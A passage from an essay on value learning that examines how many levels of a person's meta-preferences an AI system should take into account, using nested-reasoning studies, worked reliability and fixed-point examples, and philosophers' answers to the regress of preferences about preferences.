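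### Writing it down

Memory limits matter less when people have aids such as pen and paper. In a second experiment, Wilson and colleagues encouraged half of 60 participants to take their time and use pen and paper, gave them an easier practice story, and offered them £10 for a perfect score. They also built up to each depth 5 question, starting with what the last person in the chain thought and adding one person at a time. With this help, participants got 45% of the depth 5 questions right, compared with 15% without it.

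The experiment can't show whether the money or the help made the difference. Even with help, most participants got both stories right only at depths 1 and 2. But a threefold improvement from such simple methods is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit. Research on language also suggests that the limit can vary. According to a 2007 study by Karlsson that Wilson and colleagues cite, people nest clauses up to two levels deep in speech and up to three in writing.

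Repetition can also partly replace reasoning many levels deep at once. When the same people play the beauty contest game several times, their picks move towards zero, which would take ten or more steps of reasoning in a single game. In each new game, players see the last result and reason only a step or two further. The student could do something similar with a diary. She writes down her guilt, reads the entry a week later and writes what she thinks of it, then does the same with the new entry. She would reach level 3 in the third entry without thinking about more than one earlier entry at a time.

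An AI could keep such records for her, though current models aren't naturally good at this either. In a study by You and colleagues, four leading models were asked to answer directly, and their average accuracy fell from 73.5% at depth 1 to 20.0% at depth 4. The best of them, GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. That is still better than the 6.7% people managed, but an assistant that is wrong about two times in three is too unreliable to replace a good memory.

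Models do much better when they build up the answer explicitly. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model reconstruct what the first character in the chain saw, then what the second saw from the first one's point of view, and so on. With GPT-5.4, this method scored 100% on Hi-ToM, a test with questions up to depth 4. The score is weaker evidence about depth than it appears, because You and colleagues found that only three of that test's 120 depth 4 questions needed four separate events. On their own questions, the same method averaged 45% at depth 4.

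A study by You and colleagues did better by dividing the work. A language model reads the story once and writes a record of each event, noting who saw it and who knew that they saw it. An ordinary program then looks up the answer in the records. Across the four models, this method's accuracy was 70.3% at depth 4 and 81.0% at depth 5. Given perfect records for a set of 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly, compared with 73.1% when a model wrote the records. The depth of the question was no longer a problem, and the remaining errors came from turning the story into records.

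A similar division of work would suit meta-preferences. The AI could store each of the student's attitudes separately, with its direction, strength and the attitude it is about. It could then calculate the result for ten levels as easily as for two. The student would only have to say what she thinks of one written sentence about herself, and would never have to answer a question with four attitudes in it. Most people can probably do that, judging by O'Grady and colleagues' students.

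This weakens the argument from memory for a low cutoff, but only for attitudes the person already has or can form one step at a time. A record can't supply a level 4 preference to someone who has none. As with the models, the hardest part remains, which is deciding whether a rueful joke about guilt counts as a rejection of it, and how strong a rejection. You and colleagues also leave open whether explicit records would help human participants, even with the stories.

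### One sentence for every level

Some preferences cover all the levels without anyone having to list them. The student might say, "I want my considered views to take priority at every level." She doesn't need to imagine level 7 to mean this, just as nobody needs to check every even number to believe they can all be divided by two. Frankfurt similarly thought that a wholehearted commitment settles all the higher levels at once.

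This question has a parallel in the philosophy of communication. On the usual reading of Paul Grice's theory, anyone who communicates must be able to think about thoughts nested four deep. Moore, in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, argues that this requirement is too strong, because simple acts of communication can have the structure Grice described even if the speaker can't think such thoughts. A driver who flashes his headlights, for example, may just want to get another driver's attention and make it obvious that he is trying to. If Moore is right, the number of layers a philosopher finds in an act is a poor guide to how many the person acting has in mind. The same could be true of a person's preferences about herself.

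A general sentence of this kind is a problem for truncation because it concerns every level, including any above K, and the system can't place it at just one. Armstrong's methods would also have difficulty with it, because they bar a preference from affecting its own weight. It fits most naturally in the default rule D. Instead of choosing D themselves, the designers could ask the student how she wants the system to handle preferences above the cutoff.

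They can't learn much from her sentence, though. "Considered" could mean the highest level she has reached, in which case her doubt at level 3 takes priority and she studies. It could also mean the opinion she has held longest or thought about most carefully, and if that is her distrust of her guilt, she watches videos. Another student might say with equal conviction that she trusts her wants more than her opinions about them, which also covers every level and always favours the videos.

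Sentences like these are easy to say and remember, so limits on memory don't protect against bad ones. A mistaken rule about all levels affects every part of the calculation, while a confused answer about level 5 affects only one small part. Someone can also adopt such a rule quickly because it sounds wise. Steiner's worry about the disastrous things people say about meta-reasoning applies to these short, confident principles at least as much as to long chains of nested attitudes.

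## How to choose the stopping point

People's trouble with nested attitudes is a reason to be careful with high levels, but a designer can't choose K from that alone. The designer could stop where people's answers become unreliable, where another level no longer changes the verdict, where more thought isn't worth the effort, or where the person wants to stop. These rules can give different cutoffs for the same person at the same time.

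### Stopping where answers become unreliable

Few people can follow four or five nested attitudes without help, but many more can with pen and paper, so the level at which answers become unreliable depends partly on how the system asks. The rule also considers only how large people's errors are, and ignores how much the question matters. A rough answer to an important question may be worth having even when a fairly accurate answer to a trivial one is not.

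An example with invented numbers shows how the two considerations combine. Suppose a system is working out how many points a person's meta-preferences should add to or subtract from an option's score. Each of three levels has a true correction. Across people, the corrections average zero and have standard deviations of 4, 1.6 and 0.64 points, so they shrink at the same rate as in the earlier bound on what an early stop can miss. The person reports each correction, but her reports contain random errors with standard deviations of 2, 4 and 8 points, because she finds the higher levels harder. All the corrections and errors are independent.

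If the system leaves a level out, it misses the true correction. If it takes the person's report at face value, it gets the true correction right but adds her error. The squares of independent quantities add up on average, so a system that ignores every meta-level has an expected squared error of

4² + 1.6² + 0.64² ≈ 18.97

A system that stops after level 1 replaces the first term with her error at that level:

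2² + 1.6² + 0.64² ≈ 6.97

| Levels the system uses | Expected squared error | Typical miss in points |
|---|---|---|
| none | 18.97 | 4.4 |
| level 1 | 6.97 | 2.6 |
| levels 1 and 2 | 20.41 | 4.5 |
| levels 1, 2 and 3 | 84.00 | 9.2 |
| all three, weighted by reliability | 5.81 | 2.4 |

The typical miss is the square root of the expected squared error. Trusting all three levels fully is much worse than ignoring meta-preferences, and adding even level 2 at full strength cancels the benefit of level 1.

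The last row uses weights instead of a cutoff. If the true correction at some level has typical size t, the report's error has typical size e, and the system multiplies the report by w, that level contributes

(1 − w)² × t² + w² × e²

to the expected squared error. This is smallest when w = t² / (t² + e²), a fraction that statisticians call the reliability of the report. It comes to 0.80 at level 1, 0.14 at level 2 and 0.006 at level 3.

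Reliability weights can't do worse than a hard cutoff in this model, because a cutoff is a set of weights that are all 1 or 0. Here they do only slightly better, and most of the improvement comes from giving level 1 a little less than full weight. A system that stopped at level 1 and gave it a weight of 0.80 would have an expected squared error of 6.17, and adding the two upper levels reduces that error by only 0.36. A designer who expects numbers like these loses little accuracy by stopping early.

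If the system must either trust a level fully or ignore it, it should include the level when the true correction is typically larger than the error in the report. Suppose level 2 corrections had a typical size of 5 instead of 1.6, as they might in someone whose main struggle is with a strict upbringing. Her errors at level 2 are still typically 4, so the cutoff should rise to include that level. The expected squared error would be 29.41 if the system stopped after level 1 and 20.41 if it stopped after level 2. Reliability weights would lower it to 13.36.

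A cutoff also forces the system to include every level below the one where it stops. Someone might have a muddled view of her guilt but a firm, carefully considered opinion at level 3. If that level 3 correction had a typical size of 3 and an error of 1, with the other numbers as in the table, the best cutoff would still be level 1, with an expected squared error of 15.56. Weighting the levels instead would reduce that to 6.31, because the system could nearly ignore the muddled level and keep the firm opinion above it.

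### When the reliabilities are unknown or wrong

The weights work this well only if designers know how reliable the answers are. They could estimate this by asking a large group of people the same questions twice, some weeks apart. In the model, the correlation between the two rounds of answers at each level equals the ideal weight for that level. But smaller correlations take more people to detect. To distinguish a correlation of 0.14 from zero with the usual 95% confidence, designers would need at least 200 people. For 0.006 they would need about 95,000, so in practice they couldn't tell whether level 3 should get any weight.

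Overconfidence can make weights worse than a cutoff. If the designers believed that errors at level 2 were typically 2 points when they were really 4, they would give that level a weight of 0.39, and it would contribute 3.39 to the expected squared error, compared with 2.56 if they left it out. In general, any weight more than twice the ideal produces a larger expected squared error than ignoring the level.

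The model also assumes that errors are random, so averaging repeated answers reduces them. Seven independent answers would make level 2 accurate enough to include at full strength, though level 3 would need 157. But suppose people at level 2 also tend to overstate the correction by 2 points in whichever direction sounds more virtuous. Averaging wouldn't remove that bias, which alone adds 4 to the squared error, more than the 2.56 added by leaving the level out. Comparing two rounds of answers wouldn't reveal it either. A bias that everyone shares leaves the correlation between the rounds unchanged, and a stable bias that differs from person to person raises it, which would lead the designers to give the distorted answers more weight.

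An even more basic assumption is that each person has a true correction, which their reports can get wrong. Steiner suspects that people's principles don't determine any one preference exactly and may change from day to day, which counts against this assumption. The designers could define the true correction as the average of the answers a person would give on many occasions. All errors would then be random by definition, but if someone told the same flattering story about herself every time, it would count as true.

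The last assumption is that the corrections can be added together, which fails in the example of the student who feels guilty about watching videos. Her distrust cancels 80% of her guilt, so the size of the level 2 correction depends on level 1. Suppose her guilt has a weight of 1 but she reports 3. With her distrust included, the right deduction from watching is 0.2 points. A system that stops at level 1 deducts 3, and one that includes level 2 deducts 0.6. Here the higher level shrinks an error made at the lower one, which can't happen when corrections are independent and additive. An error at a higher level can also spread to the level below, as when someone wrongly reports that she rejects every standard she learned from her parents.

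### A theorem about statistical hierarchies

In 1981 the statisticians Goel and DeGroot published a result that seems to support stopping early. They studied hierarchical models, in which each level of unknown quantities depends on a level above it. For example, a pupil's test score depends on her ability, pupils' abilities cluster around their school's average, and school averages cluster around their district's average. *Hierarchical Models and Information Measures* (Cozzi, 2010) presents their theorem that data never change our beliefs about one level more than about the level below it, for a very broad family of ways to measure the change.

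Suppose four things each have a typical size of 1: the test's error, the pupil's distance from her school's average, the school's distance from the district's average, and our initial uncertainty about the district's average. One test score then removes 75% of our uncertainty (measured as variance) about the pupil's ability, 50% about the school's average and 25% about the district's.

The proof works because, as Cozzi explains, data carry information about each level only through the level immediately below, and information can be lost at each step but never gained. The test score, for example, is evidence about the school only because it is evidence about the pupil.

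A person can report her higher-level preferences directly, so the theorem doesn't show that a system can learn little about them and may as well stop. When the student says that she distrusts her guilt, the system doesn't have to infer this from how many videos she watches. The theorem's condition is more plausible for a system that only observes behaviour, but statistical levels still differ from levels of preference. A school's average helps to predict a pupil's ability, whereas a smoker's wish to quit is a judgement about her craving and does nothing to produce it. The theorem would apply more naturally if higher preferences generated the lower ones, as Steiner's "generator" camp holds.

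The theorem also compares whole levels, not single quantities within them. If 100 pupils from the same school took the test, their scores would remove about 99% of our uncertainty about the school's average, but only about 83% about any one pupil's ability. The scores would still carry at least as much information about all the pupils' abilities combined as about the school's average. Similarly, a system with a lot of data on someone might learn one of her general attitudes better than any of the particular wants that attitude affects.

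A level that carries little information can still be important. Cozzi repeats an example from the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, in which a yes or no to a marriage proposal carries about as much information, in the technical sense, as a yes or no to whether someone likes cheese. A system might learn very little about a smoker's level 1 preferences, but one of them could still be what she cares about most.

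Assumptions matter more at levels about which the data carry little information. Berger, Strawderman and Tang (2005) warn that statisticians often choose their starting assumptions for the higher levels casually. As the number of unknown quantities at those levels grows, the effects of these choices can multiply and make the results considerably worse. In extreme cases the calculation doesn't produce a valid probability distribution. This is a reason to choose the default rule in value learning carefully, because the default determines the result wherever the evidence runs out.

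The reliability model needs higher-level assumptions of this kind too. The system can't learn from one student how large people's level 2 corrections typically are, so it has to combine data on many people, which then affects how much it trusts her. Statisticians call this borrowing information, and *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Pati, 2025) analyses how quantities shared between groups affect it. Borrowing usually helps when there is little data on each person. But it would be unfair to a student who had thought about her upbringing for years, because the system would give her considered opinion a weight of 0.14 on the grounds that most people answer such questions badly.

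### Stopping when the verdict stops changing

A designer could instead let the system go up one level at a time and stop when another level makes no difference to the choice. This rule needs no estimate of anyone's reliability, and it doesn't waste effort on easy cases. If studying has a weight of 6, the student's views about her guilt can't change the choice, and the system can stop almost at once.

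A verdict that stays the same at one level may still change at the next. Suppose the student's distrust at first cancels only 10% of her guilt. Watching videos then scores 2.3 instead of 2, studying still scores 4, and the system stops at level 2 because the verdict hasn't changed. At level 3, she would have recognised that her distrust was so mild only because she was afraid of criticising her parents, and would have raised the cancelled share to 90%. Watching videos would then have scored 4.7, and the verdict would have changed to videos.

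Waiting for several unchanged levels in a row is safer, but how much safer depends on why nothing changed. If corrections are shrinking, each unchanged level is some evidence that the next will be unchanged too. But if each further level independently had a 20% chance of reversing the verdict, five levels in a row would pass without a reversal about a third of the time, and this would not be evidence about the levels after them.

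Philosophers have discussed a similar rule for people who are unsure which moral principles are correct. Such people may also be unsure how to act under that uncertainty, and so on. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, explains that if the value of an act settles after finitely many levels, considering further levels won't change the decision. But someone who has looked at five levels doesn't know whether the value has settled or will change again at a later one. Harris adds that when values converge very slowly or unevenly, one may have to look at the sequence as a whole to see that they converge.

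The system should therefore keep track of the scores as well as the verdict. If watching goes from 2 to 3 to 3.6 while studying stays at 4, the verdict has been the same at all three levels but may well be about to change. The scores also matter because the system will use the same preferences for other decisions, so a correction that makes no difference this evening might determine which job the student takes.

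Noise causes the opposite problem. The system has to consult a level to find out that it changes nothing, so it always relies on answers from one level above the point where it stops. If errors grow from level to level, as they did in the reliability model, random answers may keep reversing the verdict long after the person has run out of real opinions, and the system won't stop. Reliability weights would reduce the influence of the upper levels, but then the verdict would settle because the designers had decided to discount those levels, whether or not the person had made up her mind.

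A system can also mistake silence for agreement. If the student says nothing about her distrust, she may be content with it, or she may never have thought about it, be unable to put her doubts into words, or want the conversation to end. In each case, the system would record the next correction as zero. It would be better to record "she considered this and approved" separately from "she said nothing", and to count only approval as a reason to stop. The designers would still need a default for silence, which is likely to be the most common answer at high levels.

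### Stopping when more thought isn't worth its cost

Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* describes a related regress. Before making a choice, we can ask which decision rule to use or whether we have considered enough alternatives. Answering either question is also a decision, so we can ask how to make that one, and so on. In daily life people always stop somewhere, and the problem is to explain what makes stopping rational. Lin argues that we may stop once further deliberation is no longer clearly better than taking one of the available actions.

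This requires us to justify continuing rather than stopping, so we don't have to show that our present opinion is the best we could reach. Another view, which Harris calls "reason as far as you can" and traces to Zimmerman (2008), is that we should keep reasoning until we reach the limit of our abilities and then choose the action with the best expected value. Harris finds this too demanding. Someone walking to an important presentation may be unsure whether to pick up a five-cent coin, but it would be absurd for him to sit down and think about it until he was late. And a man who could save a drowning child by ruining his $300 shoes shouldn't delay to work out the limits of his moral uncertainty.

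Harris also has a smaller objection to how Zimmerman's rule works at the limit. At the highest level she can reach, a person may be undecided between two risk-averse theories. Choosing by expected value would then ignore the one thing she is sure of, that she should be cautious about risk. Harris suggests using something closer to the person's own view, such as the theory she finds most probable at that level. Designers face the same choice between default rules when they truncate a person's preferences.

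Harris's preferred solution is to treat further deliberation as one of the options. The man who sees the coin can pick it up, leave it, or think some more, and he should do whatever seems best given what he has considered so far. Thinking can't gain him more than five cents, so he should stop almost immediately.

Other decisions deserve much more thought. In another of the cases, an official called Ada has to choose between two environmental policies but is unsure how much future people's welfare should count. On three ways of counting it, the first policy is worth 30, 20 or 10 and the second is worth 100, 10 or 1. She thinks these ways are 30%, 40% and 30% likely to be right. The second policy scores higher, by 34.3 to 20, if she uses the weighted average, but the first scores higher, by 20 to 10, if she uses only the most likely way of counting. Because the choice affects millions of people,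 it is worth taking time to decide which rule to follow.

A value-learning system can use the same approach to decide whether to ask about another level. Suppose it has stopped at level 2, where watching videos scores 4.4 and studying scores 4. It estimates that the student's level 3 opinion is equally likely to raise or lower the score for watching by 1.2 points. If the opinion raised the score, watching would still rank first. If it lowered the score to 3.2, she would gain 0.8 points by studying instead. Since the chance of that is one half, a perfectly accurate answer is worth 0.4 points on average. The system should ask if the time and irritation of answering amount to a loss of less than 0.4 points for her.

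The value of asking falls quickly as her answers become less reliable. If she is right three times out of four, a reply against watching should lower its expected score by only 0.6, so asking is worth 0.1 points. If she is right two times out of three, the expected score falls by 0.4, which brings watching level with studying, so asking is worth nothing. Over 200 such evenings a year, a student would gain 80 points from a perfectly accurate answer but still nothing from one that was right two times out of three.

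On this approach, K varies with the decision. A system might stop at level 1 when choosing the evening's entertainment and go up to level 4 before giving advice about marriage. That seems sensible, but it doesn't suit a system that computes one utility function for a person and uses it for everything, as Armstrong's agenda proposes. Such a system would have to count the gain from another level over all the decisions it will ever make for her, so even a demanding question could be worth asking. Cheap computing also weakens the case for stopping early, but more questions would still take up the person's time, and the questions themselves might change her mind.

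The rule fails most seriously with people who are too sure of themselves. They expect to learn nothing from examining an opinion, so a system that relied on their estimates of the benefit would stop earliest where they were most overconfident. The system could make its own estimate instead, but it would have to predict the corrections at levels it hasn't looked at. Harris assumes that people can start with a quick, intuitive judgement about whether to deliberate, because otherwise they would have to deliberate about that as well. A system would need a similar judgement from its designers.

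### Letting the person choose

The remaining option is to stop where the person wants to stop. This rule is attractive because the preferences are hers, and she may know that she thinks clearly about her habits but gets lost when thinking about her upbringing. She could also ask for different treatment in different areas, such as a quick answer about entertainment and a thorough one about her career.

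A person's wish to stop at a certain level is itself a meta-preference, and it usually belongs above the cutoff it sets. If she wants the system to ignore her level 2 preferences, that is a level 3 preference, because it is about level 2 preferences. A system that stops at level 1 (K = 1) would leave it out. To follow her wish, the system has to use at least one preference from above its cutoff, and the designers have to decide to make that exception.

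The student's answer may also depend on what she wants to do that evening. When she feels guilty, she wants the system to stop at her guilt, because she thinks going any further would be making an excuse. When she resents the guilt, she wants the system to stop one level further, at the resentment. The first cutoff leads her to study and the second to watch videos, so asking her where to stop amounts to asking what she wants to do.

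The designers could avoid some of this by asking her in advance, when no particular choice is at stake, and asking again when she is in a different mood. But they would have to decide whether to show her what each cutoff would lead to. If they do, she may pick the one that gives the result she already wants, but if they don't, she will be choosing a number without knowing how it will affect her life.

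Her authority is clearest over whether the questions continue. If she says she is tired of discussing her feelings about her feelings, the system should stop asking, however valuable it expects the next answer to be. But it still has to decide how much weight to give what she has already said. If she ends the conversation after level 2, how she spends her evening still depends on the default rule. She watches videos if the system gives her distrust of her guilt full weight, and studies if it gives that distrust half weight.

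## Whether every stopping point is arbitrary, and designs that avoid choosing one

A designer who stops at level 1 because people answer badly above it has a reason for stopping there. But a critic can ask why reliability should decide the matter, and then why anyone should accept the answer to that question. Written out as premises, the argument that every cutoff is arbitrary goes like this:

1. A design that stops at level K needs a justification for stopping there and not somewhere else.
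2. Any such justification is a judgement about how much the levels should count, so it lies above level K.
3. If nobody examines that judgement, the cutoff is unjustified. If somebody does, the regress resumes one level up.

If all three are true, every cutoff is either unjustified or not really a cutoff.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies a version of this argument to AI. It starts from Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so no single ranking of outcomes can represent them all. Spizzirri argues that specifying people's meta-preferences about how to settle conflicts between values doesn't solve this problem, because meta-preferences are values too and conflict in the same way, with "no neutral Archimedean point" from which to choose between them. The regress then either ends in an arbitrary choice, which brings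 the original problem back, or continues forever and never produces a specification.

Spizzirri argues that specifying a procedure instead of values doesn't help, because philosophers who think that rational procedures construct morality disagree about what those procedures produce, and the designer has to pick one. It also doesn't help to keep every option that no other option beats on all values at once, because the system must still choose one when it acts, whether by a hidden weighting, at random or by asking a person every time.

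Spizzirri's argument has two gaps. First, Berlin's claim about liberty and mercy doesn't show that people's meta-preferences conflict as deeply as their values do. Two friends who can't agree whether a holiday should be restful or adventurous may easily agree to take turns. Second, an endless series of corrections can still settle on a definite answer if the corrections shrink fast enough. It is uncertain whether meta-preferences behave this way, but Spizzirri's two outcomes leave out the possibility.

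### How philosophers have ended the series

In his 1971 essay, Frankfurt held that a person can end the regress by identifying decisively with one of her desires, because such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no question open there. In 1987 he explained this with the example of someone checking a sum, who could always check it again but stops when she is confident that another check would give the same result.

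This is a good reply to the second premise. She stops because of what she expects more checking would show, not because of a further desire that ranks above the others. A designer who stops at level 1 because answers above it are mostly noise also relies on a claim about the world, which a study could confirm or refute. The designer relies on values only when deciding which errors matter most.

Watson objected in 1975 that a decisive commitment of Frankfurt's kind just forbids further questions, which is arbitrary. A firm forecast can still be wrong, and deciding to stop checking a sum doesn't correct a mistake in it. Similarly, a smoker who stops thinking about her craving because she is tired hasn't shown that there is nothing left to think about.

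Frankfurt later relied instead on satisfaction, which he understood as having no active wish to change one's condition. Peeters accepts that both ideas stop the regress, but argues that identification is too strong and satisfaction too weak to serve as criteria for being a person. Both would have similar problems if used as stopping rules for an AI. A system that waited for decisive commitments would find few of them, while one that accepted satisfaction would find it in people who had never thought about the matter.

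Watson's own answer does not use levels. He argues that a higher desire is only another desire, so its position gives it no special authority. He instead distinguishes wanting something from valuing it, which means judging it good or worth pursuing. On this view, if the student wants to watch videos but values her studies, the system should attend to her values, whatever level her feelings of guilt and distrust belong to.

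This removes K from the design, but the designer has to assume that a person's value judgements should guide the system more than her wants do. Watson later admitted a difficulty with this assumption, which is that people sometimes freely and wholeheartedly do things they don't judge best, just because they are fun. The student could think that studying is a better use of her evening and still be entirely at ease with choosing videos. A system that followed only her value judgements would direct her to study anyway.

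David Lewis proposed in 1989 that valuing something is desiring to desire it. A person's values are then her level 1 preferences, so the meaning of the word "value" gives a designer who wants to learn values a reason to choose K = 1. Under this definition, the student's distrust of her guilt is a preference about what she values, not one of those values. Lewis also held that something is valuable if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, in which we could imagine it as fully as possible. His theory therefore corrects mistaken values by improving the person's imagination, without adding another level.

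A definition can't settle what a machine should do, though. Someone who grew up poor may value thrift and wish that she didn't, because it stops her enjoying money she can now afford to spend. Lewis's definition classifies her thrift as a value and her wish as something else, but that doesn't mean a system acting for her should ignore the wish.

The first premise can also be challenged, because not everything people rely on needs an outside justification. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, argues that attitudes such as resentment and indignation belong to a framework that comes with human society. People can criticise and adjust particular attitudes within it, but the framework as a whole "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". He compares it to our habit of learning from experience, which nobody chose and nobody could give up. This argument supports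 a designer's choice of K less well than it supports human attitudes, because people never chose to be prone to resentment, while the designer could have picked another number.

Tarsney (2019), in *Metanormative Regress*, draws a parallel with Lewis Carroll's 1895 story about Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but asks Achilles to write down, as an extra premise, the rule that leads from them to the conclusion. He then asks for the rule that permits the use of that rule, and so on, so Achilles never reaches the conclusion. Philosophers often take the story to show that a reasoner has to use some rules without first adding them as premises. A value-learning system likewise has to apply its default rule D without first consulting a preference about D. But the tortoise never doubts the rule of inference, as Tarsney points out, whereas people do doubt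 particular ways of combining their preferences. The story does not help in choosing which rule to apply unexamined.

The argument from arbitrariness is therefore weaker than it looks, because a designer can have good reasons for a cutoff even though somebody could always question them. But the argument does establish that the person's own preferences can't fully justify the cutoff.

### When an arbitrary choice does no harm

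Arbitrary choices are often harmless. A country has to decide which side of the road to drive on, and either will do. Similarly, if K = 1, 2 and 3 all lead to the same verdict, it hardly matters that the designer had no special reason for picking 2.

To check this, the system has to ask about at least one level above the cutoff, which stopping early was meant to avoid. Designers could instead question a sample of volunteers at length and see how often another level changes the verdict. If it changed none of 300 randomly chosen decisions, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. For a system that makes ten choices a day for each user, a rate just under 1% would still mean about 36 changed verdicts per user each year. And if the sampled decisions were about how to spend ordinary evenings, they would reveal little about decisions on marriage or work.

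The designers also need to vary the default rule. The student's verdict was the same at cutoffs 1 to 3 only when the system applied her top level at half strength, a default nobody had checked.

One option can be safer even when the cutoffs lead to different recommendations. If the top level is taken at face value, watching videos leads studying by 1 point at K = 0, trails by 2 at K = 1, leads by 0.4 at K = 2 and trails by 0.8 at K = 3. Recommending studying loses the student at most 1 point, whichever of the four cutoffs is right, while recommending videos could lose her 2. A cautious designer could therefore have the system recommend studying without settling on a cutoff. This still requires answers up to level 3 and a decision about which cutoffs to consider.

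None of these checks covers levels that people haven't formed opinions about. A designer can find out that level 3 preferences rarely change anything for the people who have them, but not what people without them would have thought.

### Looking for a fixed point

The generator view, which Steiner contrasted with his patches, needs no cutoff because the same mind computes the preferences at every level. The student's opinions at level 6 would come from the same habits of thought as her opinions at level 2. A system that learned those habits could look for a set of preferences that the habits would leave unchanged.

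To illustrate this with her earlier answers, suppose the share of her guilt that she cancels follows a single rule. If the share is currently c, another round of reflection changes it to 0.8 − 0.5c.

| Highest level | Share of guilt cancelled | Watching | Studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 80% | 4.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 40% | 3.2 | 4 |
| 4 | 60% | 3.8 | 4 |
| 5 | 50% | 3.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 55% | 3.65 | 4 |
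| fixed point | 53.3% | 3.6 | 4 |

The fixed point is the share that satisfies c = 0.8 − 0.5c, which is about 53.3%. If she cancelled that much of her guilt, thinking about it again would change nothing. The verdict there is to study, as it is at every level from 3 upwards. The system can reach this verdict by solving the equation, without asking her about a fourth level.

This works because of the rule in the example. If each round of reflection instead reversed the previous one, changing c to 1 − c, there would still be a fixed point at 50%. But starting from 0%, she would alternate between 100% and 0% forever. A system that chose 50% for her would be imposing a compromise that she would never reach by reflecting.

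Other people might have several fixed points. For example, someone might take her guilt more seriously the more she trusts it, and dismiss it more firmly the more she doubts it. She could settle on cancelling none of it or all of it, depending on her mood when she began. Watching videos would score 2 in the first case and 5 in the second. Steiner suggests preferring a fixed point whose judgements resemble human ones in easy cases. That seems sensible, but somebody has to decide which cases are easy and how close the resemblance should be.

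Agreement with oneself is also a low standard. A fanatic may approve of his fanaticism, approve of that approval, and so on at every higher level, so his preferences are already a fixed point. If the search is meant to improve his preferences, it needs a standard that they don't contain.

### Does uncertainty about rules settle down?

Most mathematical results on fixed points come from work on the regress that Harris discusses, in which people are unsure which moral theory is right, then unsure which rule to follow under that doubt, and so on. Philip Trammell proved that this uncertainty eventually disappears under certain conditions, which Tarsney sets out. The person must consider only finitely many rules at each step. Every rule must rate all the options with numbers that show how much better one option is than another. Each rule must also compromise, meaning that its rating for an option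 lies strictly between the lowest and highest ratings from the step before.

These conditions guarantee agreement only if the series of steps can continue beyond all the whole numbers, as mathematicians sometimes allow. For a series that goes only first, second, third and so on, Trammell adds two more conditions: small changes in the ratings at one step must cause only small changes at the next, and the same rule must be correct at every step.

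A version of one of his examples shows how the ratings converge. A woman thinks a new job is equally likely to be worth 0 or 12 points to her, and she is evenly divided between two rules for rating it. One takes the average of the possible values. The other, more cautious, takes the midpoint between the average and the worst case. The rules first give 6 and 3. She doesn't know which is right, so she applies both rules to those two numbers, and then to the results.

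| Step | Averaging rule | Cautious rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4.125 | 3.94 | 0.19 |
| limit | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step, and both rules approach 4. Suppose she could also keep her present job, which is certain to be worth 4. At every step, the averaging rule favours the new job and the cautious rule favours the old one. She can prove that the two jobs are equally good only by looking at the whole series. For practical purposes, though, she could have stopped after three steps. Where Trammell's conditions hold and the gap closes this fast, his result supports stopping early as much as going on to the limit.

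The condition about compromise matters most. Suppose another job has a 99% chance of being worth 100 and a 1% chance of being worth nothing. She gives 99% of her confidence to the averaging rule and 1% to a rule that counts only the worst case. The worst-case rule always gives 0. The averaging rule gives 99 at the first step, about 98 at the second and 97 at the third. After 69 steps it gives less than 50, and in the limit it gives 0. An excellent job ends up with no value because of a rule she hardly believes, and she would have done far better to stop early.

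Trammell calls rules like this one stubborn, and he doubts that he can rule them out entirely. If she also had 1% confidence in a rule that counts only the best case, the two stubborn rules would never come any closer, and her uncertainty would never shrink. Preferences can be stubborn too, as when a smoker wants her craving to count for nothing, whatever else she thinks. The student's successive doubts are compromises, because each leaves her guilt with some influence.

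Tarsney thinks the conditions are too strong for a general solution. They exclude the popular rule of following whichever moral theory seems most probable, which isn't a compromise, and the many moral theories that don't rate options with numbers or don't rank them all. He also doubts the philosopher Andrew Sepielli's weaker hope that the set of options a person might be permitted to choose can only shrink at each step. If the person has a little confidence in every possible rule, no option ever leaves the set, so the process doesn't help her decide.

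### One rule that applies whatever a person believes

Tarsney's own solution is to stop at a particular place and give a reason for stopping there. Suppose a rule applied to a person only if she accepted it, or accepted a higher rule that told her how to act on her doubts about it. A reasonable person has some doubt about rules of every order, so she would never be permitted to do anything, which is absurd. Tarsney concludes that at least one rule must apply to people whether or not they believe it.

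His candidate is the enkratic principle, which requires people to act on their beliefs about what they have most reason to do. When someone is unsure about her reasons, he takes the principle to mean that she should choose the option with the highest expected value, weighting each moral view by how likely she thinks it is. The regress ends there, because her doubts about the principle itself don't count.

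Tarsney argues that a person's beliefs about morality should count and her beliefs about rationality should not, because rationality is a matter of fitting one's choices to the things one thinks important. People care about doing what they have reason to do, and acting rationally matters only because it generally helps with that. He admits that his principle gives no help to someone who is unsure about rationality. A person with excellent arguments against maximising expected value would still be required to maximise it.

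He also has a simpler argument that some rule must work like this. The correct theory of rationality, whatever it is, will require something of people, including those who reject it. Similarly, any value-learning system follows some procedure for handling a person's preferences, and that procedure applies to her even if she objects. A critic who calls a cutoff arbitrary because it applies despite her objections has to say the same about designs without a cutoff.

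Applied to value learning, Tarsney's answer would have the system learn what a person thinks matters and combine those views by a fixed rule, which her opinions about how to combine them can't change. This resembles Armstrong's standard method, but Tarsney claims his rule is part of what it means to be rational, whereas Armstrong chose his partly for convenience.

Even a rule with that status leaves open how to compare the scales of different moral theories. To calculate an expected value across theories, a person has to know how many points on one theory's scale equal a point on another's, for example how much total welfare counts the same as a given rise in average welfare. She may be unsure about that too. Tarsney suggests averaging over the possible exchange rates, which works if all moral theories measure the same underlying quantity and differ only in how much of it they assign to each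 action. He thinks they probably do but isn't certain. An AI that adds together a person's wants and her opinions about those wants also needs an exchange rate, and it is much less obvious that a craving and a regret about the craving measure the same quantity.

### Learning at every level

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, wants systems to learn at all levels at once. He argues that no feedback from people is perfectly reliable, and neither is any formula for interpreting it, so people should be able to correct how the system interprets their feedback, how it interprets those corrections, and so on at every level. He thinks designs that settle on one source of evidence, such as what people say or what they choose, stop too soon.

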